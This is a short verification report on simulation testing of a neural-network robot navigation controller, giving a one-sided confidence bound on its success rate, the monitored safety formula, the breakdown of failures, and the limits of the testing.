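> In simulator 4.2, network version 3 steers the robot to its goal within 20 seconds and without contact with probability at least 0.993, at 99% confidence, which meets the requirement of 0.99. This bound is a one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit from 4,979 successes in 5,000 runs. Each run drew a starting position uniformly from a marked area of six square metres, a floor grip uniformly from 0.4 to 0.8, and sensor errors with a standard deviation of two centimetres. A generator placed three to eight pieces of furniture, and the room contained no people or other machines. The network file, scripts and seeds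 (1 to 5,000) accompany this report. The monitor checked the formula (c > 0.005) U≤20 (g ≤ 0.3 ∧ c > 0.005) every 10 milliseconds, where c is the clearance and g the distance to the goal, in metres. The five-millimetre margin allows for movement between checks at the robot's top speed of 0.5 metres per second. The team fixed the number of runs, the method and the confidence level before the first run, and kept every run. The 21 failures were 13 late arrivals, five contacts and three simulator crashes. Versions 1 and 2 each had a test of 1,000 runs, and neither reached the threshold at 99% confidence. Before testing version 1, the team had allowed for up to five tests with a 1% error limit each, so the total chance of approving an inadequate version is at most 5%. The team tested no other requirements. A robot that makes 50 trips a day would have at most about 125 expected failures a year,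 with a best estimate of 77, if trips in use resemble the simulated ones. The team has not yet tested the network on a physical robot or with people in the room.
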